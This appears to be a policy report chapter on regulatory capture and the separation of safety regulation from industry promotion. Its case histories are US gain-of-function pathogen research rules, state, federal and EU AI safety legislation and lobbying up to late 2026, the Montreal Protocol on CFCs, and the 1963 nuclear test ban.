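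A federal advisory board on biosecurity, which NIH staff administered, recommended in December 2011 that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out key details of the experiments. Anthony Fauci and Francis Collins, two of NIH's most senior officials, co-wrote a newspaper article defending the work as "a flu virus risk worth taking". Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and reversed itself, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that it had arranged the meeting to favour publication. The government introduced its first policy on such research in the week of the vote, after the experiments were over.

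In 2014 a series of accidents at federal laboratories drew more attention. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have come into contact with live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on NIH's campus. That October the White House paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. The pause stopped 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10 of them.

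NIH commissioned a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that the study put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of US research at between 0.002% and 0.1%. The study also estimated that an escape of ordinary flu virus from a laboratory could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Combining the two ranges gives between 80 and 80,000 expected deaths a year. An NIH official who believed the lower figure and a critic who believed the higher one could honestly disagree about whether to fund the work, but an agency that promotes research will find it easier to believe the lower figure.

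### The 2017 framework and its three reviews

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a framework that required NIH staff to identify proposals likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen and refer them to a group in NIH's parent department. The group gave advice, and NIH made the final decision. The group did not publish its members' names or its reviews.

By January 2023 the group had reviewed only three projects, according to GAO. NIH decided which projects the group would see, and it had reason to refer few, since each referral could delay or stop research it wanted to fund. It may also be that few projects were dangerous enough to qualify.

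Much depended on these early judgements in the case of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the pause covered EcoHealth's coronavirus project with a laboratory in Wuhan, China. They let it continue on condition that EcoHealth stop and report if results passed a set threshold. Documents released later showed that EcoHealth's president had proposed the wording of this condition. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report a result that passed the threshold, but EcoHealth disputed this. NIH also said the viruses in the project were too different from the one behind Covid-19 to have been its source. The episode resembles the request to Japanese utilities to explain why they needed no new rule, although EcoHealth's wording did impose a limit.

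In May 2024 the government announced rules that cover more studies than before but fewer than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to UNMC's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*. Pressure from researchers could explain the narrowing, but so could officials correcting a badly drafted proposal.

### The 2025 order and the rules in December 2026

On May 5, 2025, Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern such as China, and a suspension of such research elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, puts the number of suspended projects at 40. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The totals of 21, 3 and 40 reflect different definitions of dangerous research more than changes in laboratories'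 work.

The White House was supposed to produce the new policy within 120 days but took 441. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported in September that there were signs NIH was still funding risky work. It quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised the agency on the policy and was disappointed by the delay.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 rules and the 2017 framework on July 20. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes with any biological agent, such as making it spread more easily, if serious harm to society could follow. A single review board must first examine any project that only might have such an outcome. Researchers and their institutions must certify whether their proposals qualify. Violators can lose federal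 funding for up to five years.

The board will be more independent than the group that reviewed three projects. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, it must publish a yearly report, and it may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers certify as safe. Its power to audit addresses the main weakness of the 2017 framework, under which nobody outside the funding agency checked the proposals that the agency had not referred. But the funding agencies set up the board, and it only makes recommendations to them. The president's office must also approve each agency's plan for applying the policy.

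The policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance in one passage and 120 in another. The shorter period would end on November 17, 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to November 16, includes no NIH guidance on the policy and describes the flagged projects as still paused. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the pause lasts until both the guidance and the board are in place. In practice, the strictest rule on these projects is a suspension that began as a temporary measure in 2025.

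The policy still doesn't bind laboratories with no federal funding, though it encourages them to follow it. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report dangerous work even when they fund it with other money. NIH is still writing biosafety rules, and in August 2026 it proposed extending its guidelines from genetic engineering to all biohazards.

### The case for the research and the case for an outside agency

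Researchers argue that this work can show which viruses deserve attention before they cause an outbreak, and can help test vaccines and drugs. The American Society for Microbiology said the new policy would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to spend more on safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. The society represents people who could lose grants, but a ban that stops work on tuberculosis could still lead to deaths.

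Even some supporters of tighter control dislike the policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, has argued for years that safer experiments could provide most of the same knowledge. He said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease.

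Other critics think the funding agencies should not make the final decision on grants. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* calls for an independent commission, free of agency bias and private financial interests, to replace NIH in giving final approval. The Risky Research Review Act, sponsored by Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters, would create such a commission. AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act* describes a board of scientists from outside government that would be its own agency. The table shows how the bill differs from the policies so far.

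| Rules | Who flags a project | Who reviews it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 framework | Funding agency | Group in the health department | Funding agency |
| July 2026 policy | Researcher, institution and funding agency | Single board that the funding agencies set up | Funding agency, within the ban |
| Risky Research Review Act (not law) | Applicant for funding | Independent board | Independent board |

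A Senate committee approved the bill 8 to 1 in 2024 and 11 to 2 in July 2025. The 2024 version never reached the Senate floor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). The 2025 version went onto the Senate's calendar that September, the last step recorded by Congress Docket, a bill tracker. Organised scientists may have slowed it, but most bills stall with or without opposition. The July 2026 ban also went against what the main scientific societies wanted, which is hard to explain if researchers had captured the policy. The ban more likely resulted from public anger about Covid-19 and a president who blames a laboratory for it.

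### What separation changes

The United States is now moving the two fields in opposite directions, giving the Department of Energy more influence over nuclear safety while taking some decisions about pathogens away from NIH. The case histories do not fully support either change.

Separating regulation from promotion seems to help most by making information about risks more available. The AEC hid its advisers' report and neglected safety research, Japanese regulators asked utilities to justify inaction, and NIH decided which projects outsiders would review. In each case, people with an interest in going ahead controlled what others could learn about the danger. A separate agency with its own researchers can correct this even if it doesn't change any decision to license a reactor or fund an experiment.

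Separating regulation from promotion does less to reduce pressure from politicians. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the political scientist Christopher Carrigan found that US agencies that combine regulation with other tasks tended to perform worse than more specialised ones. But he also studied the offshore drilling agency that the government broke up after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, and concluded that its oversight was weak mostly because elected politicians had wanted more oil and more revenue. If so, a separate safety agency would have answered to the same politicians, just as the NRC answered to Domenici and now answers to Trump.

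Separating regulation from promotion does not end a regulator's dependence on industry expertise. Congress ended the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote air travel in 1996, after a crash that killed 110 people. The agency still let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. An independent pathogen board would have a similar problem, because many of the Americans best able to judge an experiment with a dangerous virus depend on NIH for their grants. Members from other fields would have fewer conflicts of interest but would find it harder to notice when an applicant had understated a risk.

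The NRC also has broader authority than the separate pathogen board in Paul's bill would have. The NRC licenses every commercial reactor, whoever pays for it. The board would control only federal grants, so a company or foundation could pay for an experiment the board had refused. Refusals would reduce the total risk only if few private funders took up the rejected work, or if Congress extended the rules to them.

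Neither field has good evidence on whether separating regulation from promotion reduces severe accidents, because no country has run similar reactors or laboratories under both arrangements for long enough to compare them. The best available evidence is about how regulators behave, and it suggests that separation is worth having but easy to undo. Japan took twelve years to restore some of the economy ministry's power over reactors, and a US president began reversing the 1974 split with just an executive order.

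## Case history: AI policy from 2023 to 2026

The Atomic Energy Commission and NIH had safety rules to apply, but in 2023 most governments had none for advanced AI, so the fight was over what the first laws would require. That fight is unusually well documented because legislators published successive drafts, companies wrote letters about them, and super PACs had to report their spending. AI companies took both sides, which makes the record harder to interpret than if the industry had united against regulation.

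### How California's bill shrank

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut each model down and a yearly outside audit. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, such as mass casualties.

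In July Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed new state agency and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener made several of the changes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules. Elon Musk, who owned a competing developer, and more than 100 employees of leading AI companies supported it. The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it that September.

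Newsom said that the bill regulated models based on their size, regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, gives a similar account. But Wiener's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also selects models by the computing power used to train them. His stated objection therefore applied to both bills, which differed mainly in how much they required.

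SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it drops SB 1047's yearly outside audit, allows 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, and caps fines at $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have tied fines to the cost of computing power. For a model that used $1 billion of computing power, the fine could have reached $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

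Newsom may still have been sincere. After the veto he asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended "trust but verify", in which companies design their own precautions and the state checks the evidence. A law that mostly requires disclosure also does less damage if it covers the wrong models. The text moved towards what companies wanted in their letters, but no public document shows that Newsom acted because of the letters, and Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that he did.

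### New York narrows its bill and Illinois restores audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with Alex Bores as one of its two main sponsors, in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of some dangerous AI models, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

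| Text | Bars some dangerous releases | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
| California SB 53 (signed 2025) | No | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York RAISE, as passed | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York RAISE, as amended | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

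The amendment brought New York's rules close to California's, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) presented as an alternative to a patchwork of state laws. A common standard saves companies money without making anyone less safe. But companies could also have met both laws by following the stricter one, so the benefits of a common standard don't explain why New York had to give up its power to stop a release.

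On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers' safety practices. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the three laws as a coordinated set with shared definitions, to which New York added an oversight office and Illinois added the audits. Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, compares the three laws and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

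Pressure from companies may have weakened the early bills, but audit requirements still became law soon afterward. California's narrower law seems to have made the next ones easier to pass. This looks more like weak capture than strong capture, since the state laws cost developers little and require them to disclose information that officials would otherwise lack. It is less certain that officials can use this information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report on SB 53's first year, concludes that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

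### Europe's postponement

The European Union's AI Act started from a stricter position. The original 2021 proposal applied most of its requirements to "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately told EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the threat.

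That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and Mistral's advisers included a former French digital minister. The three governments mostly lost. As OpenAI had wanted, the final law doesn't treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, but it does place binding safety duties on the most capable ones.

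In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment then postponed some high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and others by 12 months, to August 2028. The companies got much of what they had asked for, but the European Commission had another reason to delay, since the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow.

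The postponed duties mostly concern discrimination, product safety and similar harms. The duties that address catastrophic risk, which apply to the most capable models, had taken effect in August 2025 and stayed in force. The postponement is therefore better evidence that companies can influence AI policy in general than that they weakened protection against catastrophe.

### The fight over preemption

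In the United States, companies that disliked state laws asked Congress for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1, after state attorneys general, Republican governors and child-safety campaigners had objected. Organised interests also helped defeat the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the final move against it, was partly trying to protect a state law that stops AI companies from copying musicians' voices.

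A second attempt in Congress failed later that year. President Trump then signed an order in December threatening to withhold federal funds from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Dunne credits the order with narrowing or reversing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. It did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, offered a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their 269-page draft, which for three years would override state rules on developing AI models but not rules on using them. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and could face penalties of $1 million a day. Independent organisations licensed by the federal government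 would audit them.

These duties would be stricter for developers than California's, but safety groups still opposed the draft. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the minimum set by state laws into a federal ceiling. His objection depends on how quickly the technology changes. An AI model released near the end of the three-year period might have dangerous abilities that nobody had in mind when Congress wrote the rules.

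In September, three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were drafting a stronger bill, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, though a company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Nobody had published a text, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. One of Reuters's sources was a lobbyist taking part in the talks.

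LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* attributes this bill mainly to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could cause human extinction. AI systems had also carried out several alarming cyberattacks. The bill's origin in a public warning after a run of incidents fits James Q. Wilson's account of entrepreneurial politics. The warning achieved more in a few weeks than the safety groups' lobbying had in a year, but it didn't produce a law, because Congress was about to leave for the election campaign. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a weak one on electricity costs.

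Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thinks the new members want heavy regulation but points out that a bill must survive a presidential veto. He sees this as a chance for lighter rules. If neither side gives way, legislative inertia will keep Congress from overriding the three state laws or imposing new federal duties on developers.

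### The 2026 midterms as a test of money

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rulebook. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit but barred it from spending the money on elections, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

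Nearly 30% of the $79 million went into Bores's primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, a total slightly above Sledge's earlier count. Bores finished second despite the larger spending on his side. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation.

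AI spending was little more successful in November. The table lists the main AI spending in seven close races, excluding crypto money. The data come from White and, for South Carolina, Stan. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two networks.

| Race | AI money | Result for that side |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Leading the Future) | Lost |
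| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (Alliance for a Better Future) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary (Public First) | Lost in November |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Alliance for a Better Future) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First) | Won |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary (Leading the Future) | Lost in November |
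| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary (Public First) | Won |

All seven people named in the table are Republicans, and six of them lost, so a donor who opposed Republicans without considering AI would have been right six times out of seven. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that other large donors also did badly that night. The results are therefore better evidence of a bad year for Republicans than of the effect of AI money.

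The larger losses that White reported should also be interpreted carefully. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of close races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on a single Senate race in Ohio.

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in key races. Graham's opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The industry lost, but over an unusually visible problem. People who live near a data centre can see the building and worry about their electricity bills, but they cannot see a small chance of a catastrophe. The votes show that an angry public can defeat AI companies, but not whether it would fight as hard over a safety audit.

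#### What the returns leave out

Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White's *Election results* tracker shows that crypto and AI groups got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 primaries, mostly because they backed favourites. Neither that record nor the November losses are good evidence of how much influence the groups have.

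Campaign spending against one legislator can also deter others. Suppose twenty state legislators are considering sponsoring safety bills, and one of them loses after an $8 million campaign against him. If five others then drop their plans, the donors have stopped five bills for $1.6 million each. Election returns would not show this effect, so researchers would need to find legislators who planned a bill and then dropped it. Illinois is one case against the theory, because its governor signed the strictest of the three state laws within weeks of Bores's defeat.

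The federal results also don't cover spending on state elections. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported in August that AI super PACs were trying to influence some of these races. They matter because state legislatures have written nearly all the AI safety law in the country. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

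### Influence between elections

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned funding and steering academic research, and nine mentioned controlling the information that reaches officials. Seven thought officials deferred to companies because of the companies' prestige.

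The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Their answers agree with the formal models, in which changing an official's estimate of a risk can be cheaper than funding his campaign. But the study records what experts believe, so it can't show how often these methods work, and people who study AI policy may be more suspicious of companies than the facts justify.

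*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) tested one of these channels. When US agencies propose a rule or ask for information, anyone may send a written comment. If companies use their technical knowledge to overwhelm officials, their comments should cite a lot of evidence. The study collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI, and used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited.

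Tran and colleagues found the opposite. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited 1.7 times as many sources as individual companies and over three times as many legal sources. They suggest that companies may leave legal arguments to their trade associations.

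Businesses were also no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Across all the comments, 38 organisations made 55% of the self-citations, and more of the 38 were civil society groups than businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators with information. But a company can describe how its own model behaves without citing anything, and outsiders may be unable to check the description. The study also did not measure whether agencies changed their policies in response to the comments. Companies have better ways of reaching officials than public comments, such as private meetings and testimony to Congress. The low number of citations may mean that they save their best arguments for those.

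### Rules that burden rivals

Stigler predicted that an industry would welcome regulation that kept out competitors. Critics saw an example in 2023, when Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models.

The laws that passed fit this prediction poorly. They require no licence, and their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which gives start-ups an advantage over OpenAI. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president and investors have paid for a campaign to reduce regulation.

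Anthropic is a better candidate. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 turns practices that large companies already claim to follow into legal duties, so their competitors must follow them too. A company that already does so loses little, while a competitor that has cut corners must spend more. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and had published its own safety plan years earlier, but a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would have done the same. Support for a rule that cost Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence of its motives. The record from California is mixed, since Anthropic accepted the audits in SB 1047 but had first asked Wiener to weaken other parts of the bill.

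### Safety groups as an organised interest

Safety groups also lobby, advertise and pay for campaigns. Public First outspent its opponents by nearly two to one in the Bores race. Days before Trahan published her draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation began running ads in her home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

People who write about AI rules also move between the organisations with a stake in them. Ziosi's report on SB 53 lists 13 main authors and several advisers. By the time it appeared, one author had joined Anthropic and two had joined Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work. Another author had moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law, and an adviser had gone to OpenAI. These moves don't show that the report is biased, but we would be suspicious if reactor engineers changed jobs in a similar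 pattern.

Whether these groups are a special interest depends on what they gain. A donor who only wants to avoid a catastrophe gets the same benefit as everyone else. Staff whose jobs depend on grants for AI safety gain something extra, and so may Anthropic if customers or officials trust it more. Those who gain something extra may exaggerate the danger or prefer rules that create work for people like them. The existence of these groups weakens the simplest version of the special-interest argument, in which nobody speaks for the public, but it also makes public debate depend on a few wealthy donors on each side.

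### Competition with China

Officials and companies have often argued that safety rules would help China. Abiri quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". A month later, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry uses the same argument for preemption, saying that 50 sets of state rules would slow American developers and give China an edge.

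Some officials probably believe the argument about China. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a pause in AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", although several industry leaders had just issued grim warnings about AI. If he had only been repeating what companies told him, he might have changed his position when they did.

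One of Abiri's objections is that a lead gained by dropping safety rules would not last. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also says the idea persists because it suits companies that want freedom and politicians who want a simple story.

The scope of the bills gives a better idea of what moved Congress. If Congress had acted mainly out of fear of China, it should have tried to override only the state rules that slow the development of advanced models. The House's 2025 ban would have stopped states from enforcing most rules on how people use AI, including many with no bearing on military or economic rivalry. Industry pressure or a general dislike of regulation explains that breadth better. The June 2026 draft, which covered only development, fits the China explanation more closely.

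The Senate's behaviour also shows that rivalry with China cannot fully explain US policy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban while Vance and the companies were warning about China. In September 2026, its leaders were discussing a power to block American models, even though competition with China had not eased.

Fear of China is probably the main reason few American politicians support limits on the speed of AI development. It is a much weaker explanation for why California dropped the audit requirement or gave developers 15 days to report an incident, because audits and prompt reports could embarrass a large developer but would hardly slow it down.

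## Cases in which governments cut a risk

California dropped the audits from its AI bill, but governments have sometimes imposed strict limits on dangerous activities that an industry or an armed service wanted to continue. These cases are evidence against the strongest form of the special-interest argument, which implies that no government will cut a risk while an organised group profits from it. The evidence is weaker if the group had already stopped objecting, or if the government had given it something in return for its consent.

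### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. NASA scientists later simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing, and it lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

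DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity in a business worth about $1 billion a year. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont defended that business. DuPont and other producers paid for research, and DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

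Johnson Wax stopped using CFCs in its sprays in 1975, before the government acted. Other companies followed, and in 1978 federal agencies banned most aerosol uses. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits on CFCs, and DuPont helped to organise an alliance of producers and users to oppose them. The alliance's task was easy because the public had lost interest. The National Academy of Sciences then cut its forecast of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, so honest scientific error explains part of the lull in regulation that followed.

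DuPont spent about $70 million on CFC substitutes in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005). It then stopped because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained legal.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. The next year DuPont's scientists calculated that continued growth in CFCs would cause significant ozone loss. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported a global limit on emissions, although it still saw no immediate hazard. It added that substitutes could be on sale in about five years if governments provided the incentive.

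Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont saw a commercial opportunity in a ban on CFCs. CFCs earned little profit by then, and the substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price. A substitute that sold for five times the price but replaced only 40% of the volume would double the revenue. Buyers had little reason to oppose a ban, because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Olson's logic favoured safety in this case, because the gains from a ban went to a few chemical companies while its costs were spread across everyone who bought their products.

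Profit cannot be the whole explanation, because DuPont already knew about several of the substitutes in 1980 and shelved them. A law had since become more likely. DuPont's environmental manager and the director of the industry alliance both believed that strict US rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. A treaty would also bind European producers, which made it better for DuPont than a US law.

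Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Members would freeze CFC production at 1986 levels and then halve consumption by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. DuPont's internal assessment had recommended only a freeze. France joined even though its main producer, Atochem, opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. The treaty also barred members from importing CFCs from countries outside it, so no country could win export markets by refusing to join.

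Free-riding was less tempting than usual. The EPA estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and, even if no other country made cuts, bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths.

Smith (1998) describes DuPont as lobbying for a stronger agreement from 1986 onwards, but a letter from its chairman suggests that the company moved more slowly. In the letter, dated March 4, 1988, and quoted in the Greenpeace campaign group's case study *Du Pont*, he turned down three senators' request that DuPont honour its old promise and stop producing CFCs. Later that month, an international panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Congress was considering a bill stricter than the treaty at the time, according to the Los Angeles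 Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries switch. The same year Congress taxed the producers' windfall profits and limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a family of weaker ozone-depleting gases that DuPont was promoting as replacements for CFCs. DuPont had argued that industry could not do without these substitutes, but by then Congress was willing to overrule the company on matters important to its profits.

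#### Whether the treaty worked

Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. WMO, the UN's weather agency, expects the ozone layer to recover in 2066 over Antarctica and in 2040 over most of the world. The size of the hole still varies widely from year to year with the weather. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026), the US agency that measures it with NASA, reported that it could have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been as high as in 2000.

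The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would shrink. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) put the leakage at 3.6% for most of these chemicals and found that this use had grown by 163% since 2000. It estimated that the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years, to 2073. The original exemption looks like an honest mistake. If governments keep it now that scientists have corrected the figure, industry pressure will become a more plausible explanation.

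Scientists can detect violations of a CFC ban by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and data from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. Scientists may lose this ability because the global monitoring network is shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

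### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

The Castle Bravo test of 1954 spread radioactive fallout over Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. Fallout from later tests reached people in the countries that conducted them. Researchers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive isotope that bones absorb. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In 1961 a new group, Women Strike for Peace, organised marches in about 60 American cities. These campaigners were devoted to a cause, and Olson admitted that his theory did not explain such people well.

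Under a nuclear test ban, the weapons laboratories stood to lose the experiments their work depended on. In 1957 the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence told President Eisenhower that a few more years of testing could produce bombs with almost no fallout. Two years later Albert Latter of RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force, calculated that exploding a bomb inside a huge cavern would muffle the shock, so the Soviet Union might be able to test in secret. His calculation gave people who opposed any ban their best argument, and a later experiment confirmed the muffling effect.

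The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. Negotiations for a complete ban stalled over inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three. That summer the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed to ban only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect with its own instruments.

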